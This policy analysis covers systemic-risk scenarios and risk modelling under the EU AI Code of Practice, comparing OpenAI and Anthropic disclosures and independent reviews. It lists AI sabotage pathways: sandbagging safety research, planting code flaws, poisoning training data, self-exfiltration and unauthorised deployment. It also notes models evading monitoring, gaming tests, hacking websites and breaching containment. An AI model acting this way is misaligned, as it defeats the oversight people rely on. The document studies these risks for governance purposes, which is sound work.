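With the best AI available in October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. It was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell. According to the simulated experts, AI tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues trace part of the fall to the estimation method. The simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had, which pulled the average down.

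Human and simulated experts both estimated one scenario, which gives some idea of how far to trust the rest. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and these differences multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. The human estimates were not fully reliable either, as one expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was only a third of the value without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right, but a provider can still use the study's design.

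The study also leaves out safeguards. The team assumed that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous capabilities, because determined attackers could usually get around the protections of the time. The team suggests that others add a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains such access.

### A worked example

The following example uses that factor to judge a set of safeguards. All its figures are invented.

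Suppose that, without the model, criminals make 40 ransomware attempts a year in some region. Five per cent succeed, and each success costs €5m. The expected loss is 40 × 5% × €5m = €10m a year.

The 5% could come from an event tree with a 25% chance of entering the network, a 50% chance of then spreading through it, and a 40% chance of then locking enough files to force a payment. If tests and expert estimates suggest that the model would raise the chance of entry to 40% and the chance of locking enough files to 50%, the overall chance of success doubles to 10%. If the model also attracts new attackers, bringing the number of attempts to 60, the expected loss with an unprotected model is 60 × 10% × €5m = €30m, and the uplift is €20m.

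If safeguards deny attackers the uplift in 80% of cases, a fifth of it remains, or €4m a year. If they work in only 50% of cases, €10m remains. A company could weigh this €6m difference against the cost of the better safeguards and the legitimate requests they would block.

The result depends heavily on where the safeguard acts. The calculation assumes that in 80% of cases it removes the whole uplift, including the extra attempts. If the criminals instead make all 60 attempts, and the safeguard only returns the chance of success to 5% in 80% of them, the average chance of success is 6%, the expected loss is €18m and the residual uplift is €8m, twice as much as before.

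It also matters what the 80% measures. The relevant figure is how often the actor in the scenario, given their skill and patience, fails to get the help they need. A company might instead find that its filter refuses 80% of harmful requests and enter that number, which ignores that attackers can try again. If each try had an independent 20% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten tries would succeed about 89% of the time.

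### What a second scenario adds

So far, the company has considered only a frequent and fairly small harm. Suppose someone could also cause an outage costing €2bn, and the unprotected model raises the yearly probability of such an outage from 0.5% to 1%. The expected yearly loss rises from €10m to €20m, so the uplift is €10m. Safeguards that work in 80% of cases reduce the uplift to €2m.

| Expected amount per year | Ransomware | Outage | Both |
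|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without the model | €10m | €10m | €20m |
| Loss with an unprotected model | €30m | €20m | €50m |
| Uplift, unprotected | €20m | €10m | €30m |
| Residual uplift, safeguards work in 80% of cases | €4m | €2m | €6m |
| Residual uplift, safeguards work in 50% of cases | €10m | €5m | €15m |

A company that left out the outage would estimate the residual uplift at €4m, when the true figure was €6m. If it had decided to accept up to €5m, it would wrongly conclude that its safeguards were sufficient.

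Even €6m may be too low, because it is calculated as if the safeguards worked equally well against both attackers. People capable of causing a €2bn outage are probably better than an ordinary ransomware group at getting past filters. If the safeguards stopped them in only 20% of cases, the outage would contribute €8m to a total of €12m. A company that wrote only the ransomware scenario would have no reason to test its safeguards against the stronger attacker.

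A more serious problem is that the averages don't show how losses are spread over time. With safeguards that work in 80% of cases, the expected annual loss is similar for ransomware (€14m) and the outage (€12m). But the ransomware losses arrive in modest amounts every year, and would total €300m even if all 60 attempts succeeded. The outage costs €2bn in six years out of 1,000 and nothing in the rest. Firms and insurers can plan for modest annual losses, but a €2bn outage could bankrupt companies or cut off hospitals, with consequences that the €2bn may not include.

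An estimated average can also be too low because people base it on typical cases. Suppose a ransomware attack normally costs the €5m used in the calculation, but one in a hundred spreads out of control and costs €1bn. The true average is then about €15m, three times as much. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method. They think that damage per attack probably has rare extreme values, that experts find these hard to judge intuitively, and that future studies should model them separately.

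They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, which is easier to compare with a legal or political limit. In the example, the yearly chance of a €2bn loss is 0.5% without the model, 1% with an unprotected model and 0.6% with the better safeguards. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, concerns risks of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1bn in damage. The outage is large enough to fall within that definition, but a typical ransomware attack is far too small.

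Someone still has to choose the limit. METR's August 2025 template cited one possible tolerance, at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The invented outage would fall well within that limit even without safeguards. By November, METR had dropped the example and kept only a general suggestion to multiply impact by likelihood, which brings back the problem with averages.

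### Loss of control and manipulation

Ransomware suits this method unusually well because criminals were already attacking firms before they had AI, which gives a patchy baseline, and security researchers roughly agree on the steps. According to Jackson and colleagues, no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK exists for chemical and biological weapons, loss of control or manipulation. Even in cyber offence, Murray and colleagues found it hard to handle attacks that do not yet happen. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, so an analyst cannot use a percentage increase to estimate how many would try with AI.

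Loss of control combines several of these difficulties. Uplift means little when the danger comes from the model itself, because there is no comparable event without the model. The analyst has to estimate both whether the model could escape oversight and whether it would try, but a capability test addresses only whether it could. A model might also behave well because it recognises the test, a possibility that METR's template includes among its scenarios. Experts also lack historical cases against which to calibrate their judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a separate section on loss-of-control risk assessment among its research needs.

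Mapping the pathways and testing each barrier may be more useful here than calculating a yearly loss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the other companion paper, describes one such method, which Chin developed. The analyst characterises a risk along seven dimensions, including intent, competence and reach, then maps the steps from hazard to harm without having to quantify them. In the sabotage case, a company could plant flaws in its own code and count how many its reviewers catch. This would measure how well one barrier works, even if nobody could say how often a model would attempt sabotage.

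Touzet and colleagues would like to go further for the most severe risks. The five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, all combine probability estimates with guarantees that certain events cannot happen. AI developers cannot yet offer such guarantees, because they poorly understand a model's internal workings and do not design them piece by piece.

Even the pathway is unclear for harmful manipulation. A cyber attack has recognisable stages, and it usually becomes clear eventually whether it has worked. An influence campaign may consist of millions of small nudges alongside ordinary politics and advertising. Experiments can measure whether AI-written text changes people's minds, and METR's template lists two such studies. But an analyst would still have to estimate how many people would see the text, how long the effect would last and whether it would change an election.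 METR left the risk tier for manipulation blank.

### Do the numbers inform or mislead?

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on AI risk modelling with 22 experts, many of whom had doubts about the numbers. People who favour quantification wrote the workshop report, and three of them also worked on the cyber study. Readers therefore cannot dismiss the objections as coming from opponents of the method, though a committed sceptic might argue them more forcefully.

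Some participants feared that elaborate models would give a false sense of accuracy. In the invented example, the unprotected uplift is €20m if the chance of success with the model is 10%, but €11m if it is 7% and €35m if it is 15%. Experts could easily disagree by that much about the chance of success, so €20m would look more accurate than it is. Touzet and colleagues, who support quantification, warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones.

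They reply that estimates can be given as ranges or distributions to show their uncertainty. Murray and colleagues add that published figures let experts see exactly where they disagree, whereas two people can both call an attack "unlikely" and have very different probabilities in mind. Rankings may also be more reliable than totals. In the example, safeguards that work in 80% of cases leave less uplift than those that work in 50%, whichever chance of success is correct. This helps a company choose between safeguards, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on the total.

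The models are also hard to check. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the purpose of the models is to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model separately and testing how much the result changes when an uncertain input changes. They accept that a model can pass these checks and still be wrong. The problem may get worse as criminals adopt AI for routine work, because it will be harder to observe what they could do without it, and the baseline will rest on increasingly old data.

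Dependence between steps can change the estimated chance of success several-fold. Three steps with a 50% chance each give a 12.5% chance of success overall if they are independent. If the same attackers tend to succeed at all three, the figure could be as high as 50%. Jackson and colleagues think AI makes such dependence more likely, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Most current risk models still assume independence. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous one, but this works only if the experts can think that way. Modelling every link is rarely practical, because even ten factors form 45 pairs.

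The workshop's most important objection for the Code is that any set of scenarios leaves some out, so the total is likely to be a lower bound on the risk. Jackson and colleagues consider a lower bound good enough for finding the main pathways or comparing safeguards, but poorly suited to setting thresholds or assuring anyone that a system is safe. It is also poorly suited to deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, because a signatory that finds the total tolerable has shown only that the risks it thought of are tolerable.

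Several participants favoured using more than one model, as weather forecasters do. If risk models with different assumptions all rank one safeguard above another, that ranking is more credible. The shared ranking is weaker evidence if the models all rely on the same few experts and incident reports. It is weaker still if language models supply the estimates, because an AI system would then be helping to judge how dangerous AI systems are, and it might have the same blind spots as the model under assessment.

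A purely verbal assessment is no safer than a numerical one. A company that writes "probability: unlikely" has also left out scenarios and made assumptions about dependence, but outsiders can't recalculate its estimate. The risk matrix in the UK's National Risk Register is one option in between, placing threats in bands of likelihood and impact. A signatory could reasonably use bands for loss of control and numerical ranges for ransomware.

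The Code requires state-of-the-art modelling, but specialists do not agree on what counts as state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced AI, and reports that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. For now, signatories can defend a wide range of methods, and the AI Office would find it difficult to reject one merely because it contains no numbers.

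## What have providers disclosed about their scenarios?

Signatories send their full Model Reports to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires them to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must give high-level results of the risk assessment and describe the mitigations, but the measure does not mention scenarios. Signatories do not have to publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

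A company can comply with the Code without publishing any scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic have still released enough to show how they think about several of the risks, though neither wrote its documents only for the Code. Companies had safety policies before the Code existed, so *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) could match existing practices to the Code's measures in the month the Code appeared.

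OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of its Framework under the Code, and it also serves as the document that California's SB 53 requires. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026, the company said that the Preparedness Framework, an older voluntary policy, was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI records the results for each model in a Model Report and publishes some details in the system cards that accompany major releases.

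Anthropic's fullest public account is a series of risk reports under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The February edition, *Risk Report* (2026), covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use. Anthropic says the report may meet some regulatory requirements and that separate documents will deal with the rest. A risk missing from the report may therefore still appear in a Model Report that outsiders have not seen.

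### What the two companies state for each risk

The table compares OpenAI's May 2026 framework with two Anthropic reports. Anthropic published the February report under version 3.0 of its policy. By the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the policy had reached version 3.3, according to Anthropic's version history.

| Risk and source | Actor | Pathway | Size of harm | Probability | Effect of mitigations |
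|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: OpenAI, May | Novices with a basic technical background; experts | Capabilities, without a sequence of steps | General example: over 50 deaths or $1bn | Estimated but not published | Described, not quantified |
| Same risk: Anthropic, February | People with limited resources; moderately resourced teams | Obtaining and using a chemical or biological weapon | Catastrophic; for novel weapons, potentially far beyond COVID-19 | Overall risk in words, from "very low" to "low" | Separate assessments for basic and enhanced protections |
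| Cyber offence: OpenAI, May | Small organisations; a model acting alone | Capabilities, with examples of attacks | Same general example | Estimated but not published | Described, not quantified |
| Cyber offence: Anthropic, August | No separate threat model | None | None | None | None |
| Loss of control: OpenAI, May | The model | Examples of behaviour, such as evading monitoring | Same general example | Estimated but not published | Described, not quantified |
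| Loss of control: Anthropic, August | The model | Eight named pathways | Catastrophic | Overall risk "low" | In words, such as "likely to be mitigated" |
| Harmful manipulation: OpenAI, May | Not stated | Influence operations and election interference, without steps | Same general example | Not yet estimated | Monitoring after release, not quantified |
| Harmful manipulation: Anthropic, August | No separate threat model | None | None | None | None |

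Anthropic's reports have a gap on cyber offence because of the level of harm the company chose to cover. It reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as those that threaten human existence or fundamentally destabilise global systems. The ransom attack on several hundred hospitals would probably fall short of that, but it could easily be a systemic risk under the AI Act. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the August report's core threat models omit cyber risk, but acknowledges the argument that cyber attacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

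Some of the missing material appears in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber attacks and influence operations. A scenario writer can learn from these cases who the attackers are and what they try, but less about what people could do with stronger models, since all but one of the cases involved models below Anthropic's most capable classes.

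OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths or $1bn in damage fits some risks better than others. A successful campaign to distort an election could do great harm without killing anyone or destroying property. OpenAI gives the figure as an example of severe harm, not a minimum, so it does not exclude such a campaign, but readers cannot tell from it how large the campaign would have to be to count as severe.

Anthropic's verbal ratings have a different weakness, which is that readers can see the risk is rising but not by how much. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". For a later model, Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models. In August it raised the misalignment rating to "low".

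### A developed scenario and a thin one

Anthropic's February account of sabotage is among the most developed scenarios that a signatory has published. It starts with an organisation that relies heavily on a model, for instance to write critical code. The model could use this access to "manipulate decision-making, insert and exploit cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and raise the risk of a later catastrophe in other ways. Anthropic allows for a model that pursues dangerous goals persistently, one that does so only in some situations, and one that makes innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. It then lists eight pathways:

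- deliberately doing poor work across a broad range of safety research
- undermining particular safety research
- planting hidden flaws in code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
- running inside the company for a long time without authorisation
- sabotaging research at other large AI developers
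- distorting decisions in major governments

Anthropic also explains what would change the likelihood. It considers the harm very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people closely review their output. If models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with little supervision, it considers the harm highly plausible, depending on the models' goals and how well people monitor them. An outsider can check whether conditions at the company have moved from one case towards the other.

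OpenAI's entry on harmful manipulation is much less detailed. It lists types of event ("influence operations, election interference, or other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion"), but OpenAI does not say who runs the campaign, what the model contributes or how many people it reaches. A tester would not know whether to imitate a political consultant with one chatbot account or a state agency with thousands of fake profiles. The entry also has too little detail for anyone to work out where monitoring would interrupt the campaign.

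The size of the harm in the sabotage scenario is still unclear. Anthropic is most concerned about sabotage that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more in relative terms, but its definition does not give the starting likelihood, so readers cannot calculate the absolute increase. A 50% rise would add half a percentage point to a likelihood of 1%, but five points to a likelihood of 10%.

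In August, Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a formal argument. By thezvi's account, it divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment that the company knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across a broad range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk has three factors:

Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that mitigations fail to stop

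The total is the sum over the three kinds. The last factor corresponds to the residual uplift in the ransomware example. Anthropic, however, fills in the factors mostly with words, which a reader can't multiply. For example, it judges severe unknown misalignment of the broad kind "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

thezvi agrees that the formula is correct as accounting but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. The blogger also rejects Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, on the grounds that ruling out eight pathways does not rule out a ninth. A company that has prepared for each pathway on its own list has shown little about how it would cope with a surprise. This is the same weakness that participants in the risk modelling workshop saw in any set of scenarios, and Anthropic's argument is particularly exposed to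 it because the conclusion depends on the list being good enough.

According to thezvi, the August scenario is also narrower in that it excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, whereas the February account included innocent mistakes. A model that accidentally corrupts safety research could do as much damage as one that does so deliberately, so the narrower definition may leave out a real pathway to harm.

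Anthropic has worked out its other scenarios less fully. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the August report, describes the threat models for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons as less formalised.

### Why tiers take the place of scenarios

OpenAI says it develops risk scenarios and tests its models against them, but its public framework consists mainly of capability tiers. The framework has three tiers for cyber offence. At Tier 1, a model offers roughly what public sources do, or material help with known methods of attack. At Tier 2, it substantially helps small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. At Tier 3, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack from a single high-level instruction.

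Each tier implies a scenario. Tier 2, for example, could describe a small criminal group that used to attack one firm at a time and now attacks fifty. But the tier does not specify the number of attacks, the victims or the loss from each. A company that judges a model only by its tier may know that the danger has increased without knowing what its safeguards have to stop.

The tiers do help with the problem of a moving baseline. For chemical and biological threats, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This baseline stays fixed while criminals and researchers adopt AI, whereas a baseline of current tools would make each new model look less important. The 2021 baseline is still as hard to observe as any other baseline without AI.

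The type of actor a company assumes in a biological scenario can also determine when it introduces safeguards. Anthropic chose stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical education develop biological weapons. It describes the decision as precautionary. If its scenario had included only trained virologists, the same test results might have led to a different decision.

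The companies give several reasons for what they leave out. On nuclear weapons, OpenAI points out that much of the necessary knowledge is secret and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It concludes that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting, and it is working with national security bodies on how to assess the risk. Because OpenAI's own analysis is limited, the nuclear scenario might be incomplete even if the company sent the AI Office everything it has.

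Anthropic says it redacted its Mythos Preview report to remove text that would make misuse easier and commercially sensitive text whose publication would not bring enough public benefit. The concern about misuse is convincing for laboratory steps or a working method of evading filters, but much less so for an estimate of how many people might attempt an attack, or for the fact that such an estimate exists. A company could publish the actor, the size of harm and a broad range of probability while keeping the technical pathway secret.

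OpenAI explains its lack of a manipulation scenario by describing its approach as exploratory, not by citing secrecy. It believes that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. This has some merit because influence campaigns are diffuse, but those who monitor still have to decide what to look for, and a scenario would help them. METR's template also lacks a manipulation scenario. The omission fits poorly with the Code's duty to estimate risks, which covers manipulation too.

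OpenAI discussed the Code again in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It cites system cards, outside testers and its two frameworks as evidence that its practice matches the Code. It also describes a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its most advanced cyber models. The document contains no scenario and no estimate of how much that programme reduces cyber risk.

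### What independent readers found

METR, the nonprofit that wrote the template, has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training, which aims to give a model the intended goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

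The scenario's pathway was blocked because the model could not complete the steps, and the barriers had not yet been seriously tested. A more capable model would not have that limitation, so Anthropic would have to show that monitoring and review could stop it. Anthropic's February ratings would provide little evidence of that.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring, one of the main barriers, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

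thezvi reached a similar doubt from public information. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company discovered this only in a large retrospective review, after incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic's argument relies on noticing misbehaviour at least once before it causes a catastrophe, so a failure to notice it promptly is relevant even though no catastrophe followed.

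The August report also disclosed a failure in the safeguards against biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block dangerous help did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. The February report had listed these filters among the main protections while the gap was still open. A scenario with a contractor as the attacker might have prompted someone to check whether the filters covered that traffic. Testing how well the filters recognise dangerous requests would not have revealed the problem.

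METR has been more critical of Anthropic's section on automated research and development, in which AI systems greatly speed up technical progress. This is not one of the four specified risks, but OpenAI treats AI self-improvement as a source of loss of control. Anthropic rated the risk very low in February, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. For the August edition, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but disagreed about the tier, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

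METR had extensive access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore has to take much of the reasoning on trust, and METR adds that the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

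Evidence on biological weapons is hard to check for another reason. Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* found that this conclusion depends mostly on sessions in which people question the model and assess its ideas, strategic judgement and technical advice. Outsiders cannot easily repeat these sessions because they would need similar experts and, for some questions, the same level of access.

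METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took a more comparable approach. The pilot examined the same type of event, a rogue deployment of AI agents inside a company, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Meta took part even though it has not signed the Code.

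Exercises of this kind are rare. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra worries that it is too early to talk about auditing while there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

Public documents cannot show how many scenarios a signatory has written, which ones it considered and dropped, what probabilities it has reported to the AI Office, or whether its testers were as skilled as the attackers in its scenarios. The length of a public document also does not reliably indicate how much private work the company has done or how good that work is. The table therefore compares what the companies disclose and does not rank how well they comply.

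### An open pipeline for evidence under the Code

Researchers can also test models without waiting for providers to disclose more. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) grouped 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four specified systemic risks and ran them on 18 models from nine providers. They published their code, data and results, so others can repeat the tests or change the assumptions.

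The pipeline has three stages. First, each model answers the original test item. This result serves only as a reference, because the model may have seen the public benchmark in training. Next, the model answers altered versions of the item, with different wording, tone or framing, or with a follow-up asking it to reconsider. Finally, another AI model places the request in a realistic setting, with a job description for the tested model, invented documents and some pressure to complete the task. If the benchmark has no fixed marking rule, two language models grade the answers.

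Higher scores mean safer behaviour. Dashboard users can choose between the average over all altered versions and a worst-case score, which counts only the model's lowest result on each item. The worst-case score is closer to what a persistent attacker would find. The models' worst-case scores were between 14 and 37 points lower than their averages.

The table shows results for five signatories of the Safety and Security chapter, out of 100. They correspond to the worst-case setting.

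| Provider | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 67.5 |
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 |
| Google | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 | 50.9 |
| Mistral | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 17.9 |

Seven of the nine providers, including four of these five, scored lowest on harmful manipulation, which is also where the published scenarios are thinnest. Some of these low scores may come from test items whose meaning changed when they were rewritten. In a blind check of 96 rewritten items, a human judge found that 83% still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did.

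The scores also depend on which models the team chose. Google's scores come from Gemini 3.6 Flash and the openly downloadable Gemma 4 31B, and Anthropic's from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so they provide little evidence about either company's most capable models. Mistral's low scores are harder to attribute to the choice of models, since both of its models did badly and did worse in the realistic settings. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 57 on the reworded items and 39 in the realistic settings, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85 to 91.

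A model that readily complies with dangerous requests may still pose little risk if it is too weak to help. The dashboard therefore lets users combine the safety score *s* with a measure of general capability *c*:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user sets the weight *w* between 0 and 1. A hypothetical model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 would have a combined score of 80 if only safety counts, 40 if only capability counts, and about 57 if the two count equally. Changing *w* can substantially change how models rank. METR's view that Anthropic's risk was low mainly because of limited capabilities corresponds to a high *w*, at which more capable models would score lower even if their behaviour stayed the same.

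The realistic settings in the pipeline are not systemic risk scenarios in the Code's sense. Each one puts a single request in context and ends with the model's answer. It does not cover the attacker's later steps or include estimates of how often anyone would try, how much damage would result, or how much more the model would help than a search engine. A signatory could use a low score as evidence that one barrier, the model's refusal, is weak at one step of a pathway.

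Readers may take the scores as a measure of legal compliance, although Emmerson and colleagues do not present them that way. In a survey of 21 people who had explored the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

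## Who in effect decides what the scenarios contain?

The provider's staff write the scenarios, and nobody outside the company has to approve them before release. Outsiders still influence the content. The Code's drafters chose the risks that every signatory must cover, other providers help define good practice, and the AI Office can send signatories information they must consider. Contractors and academic experts have no formal say, but companies may adopt their methods.

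The content of the scenarios also depends on who writes them inside the company. According to the European Commission's study of Commitment 8, a signatory must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The Code does not assign the scenarios to any of them. A team that owns the risk of a product launch may prefer scenarios that its safeguards already handle. An assurance team has more reason to look for scenarios that those safeguards don't handle, because its job is to check other people's work.

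### The dispute over which risks count

The drafters made the biggest decision about content when they chose the four specified systemic risks. A signatory must define capability tiers for all four, however remote it considers them. For any other risk, it may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Whether a signatory writes scenarios for those other risks depends on its own search. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation concerned with responsible AI, explains that this search must start from a broader set of risk types that includes harm to fundamental rights. The signatory can review the whole set, conclude that none of it amounts to a systemic risk from its model, and write no further scenarios.

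Several legislators who had negotiated the AI Act objected to a draft of the Code that made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They thought this narrowed a law that the Parliament and the member states had already agreed. In their view, advanced capabilities are one way to decide which models the Act covers, but the provider of a covered model must assess all of its systemic risks, which can include discrimination and election manipulation.

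The drafters read the definition differently. In the statement accompanying the European Commission's chapter, they call the condition about the most advanced capabilities the definition's core component. They asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks that meet this condition.

The wording of Article 3(65) supports the drafters on this point, because it applies the condition to the risk and not only to the model. But it does not exclude fundamental rights, which the article lists among the things a systemic risk can harm. A model that could read and cross-reference millions of people's private messages for a government would threaten fundamental rights through a capability that weaker models lack. Harms such as biased hiring advice are harder cases, because a mediocre model can cause them just as well. The final Code is somewhat closer to the legislators'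 position, since it requires signatories to consider the broader set when they compile their lists, but it leaves the conclusion to each signatory.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticize the Act itself. They see no clear reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They think the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does a better job. It lists categories of systemic risk that very large platforms must address, including negative effects on fundamental rights and elections.

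In their account, systemic risk can also arise when several models fail together, or when companies and authorities build a model into a platform or an institution. The Code's scenarios fit these cases poorly because each provider writes about risks from its own model. Suppose several banks used different companies' models, all trained on similar data, and the models all advised selling the same assets during a panic. It would not be obvious which provider should write that scenario.

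Hacker and colleagues' example of the platform case is xAI's Grok, which produced large numbers of intimate images of people without their consent on the social network X. xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter, but it could argue that the chapter does not require a scenario for this, since less advanced image generators can do much the same.

The AI Office seems to take a broader view of systemic risk than the Code's drafters did. The Commission mentioned fundamental rights when enforcement began, and the Office is paying for technical work on "sociotechnical" risks as a fifth category. A signatory that finds no systemic risk beyond the Code's four categories will probably have to explain why.

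### Providers as a group

Signatories also take their standards from one another through the Code's definition of best practice. The definition covers providers in general, so Meta helps to set the standard even though it has not signed the Code.

The Code does not specify how many providers must accept a method or how to establish that they have. Providers can read each other's public documents, borrow from templates such as METR's, and compare notes in the Signatory Taskforce. Recital (e) of the European Commission's chapter encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Measure 1.1 also lets them use forecasts and surveys produced with other providers when they estimate how soon a model will reach the next risk tier. That could avoid a lot of duplicated work, but if several providers rely on the same forecast and it underestimates the pace of progress, they will all write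 scenarios about models weaker than the ones they are about to release.

Shared practice could be especially weak on harmful manipulation, where a company whose scenario had little detail would not obviously fall below what OpenAI and Anthropic have published. The stricter standard for risk modelling and recital (f) both work against this. Under the recital, a provider's own more efficient method should count as an advance in the state of the art, and be considered for wider adoption, if the provider can show that it gives equal or better safety. One ambitious company could therefore raise the standard for the rest, provided the others and the AI Office learn what it did.

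### What the AI Office and its advisers can add

Measure 2.1 gives the AI Office its most direct influence. When a signatory compiles its list of possible risks, it must take into account relevant information from the Office, from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises the Office, and from other initiatives the Office endorses for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Office may send this information privately or publish it. Measure 3.3 also requires signatories to take into account what they gathered under Measure 2.1 when they model the risk.

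A signatory can take information into account without adopting it. If the AI Office described a plausible attack on water utilities, the signatory would have to consider it but could decide that its model would not make the attack more likely to succeed. Measure 2.2, which covers the scenarios, does not mention outside information. The signatory could therefore accept that cyber offence is a serious risk but write its scenario about an attack on hospitals instead of water utilities.

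The Scientific Panel has so far influenced the AI Office's questions more than providers' scenarios. The Commission appointed the Panel's members in June 2026, in their personal capacity. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The companies had to list every instance in which models breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments as a result.

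Such requests can affect scenarios without prescribing any. A company that has just explained to its regulator how a model got out of a test environment would find it hard to omit that possibility from its next assessment. When the Panel met on 23 November, however, its members were still deciding what their initial work on the four specified risks, sociotechnical risks and evaluations would cover. Signatories wrote their first scenarios without advice from the Panel.

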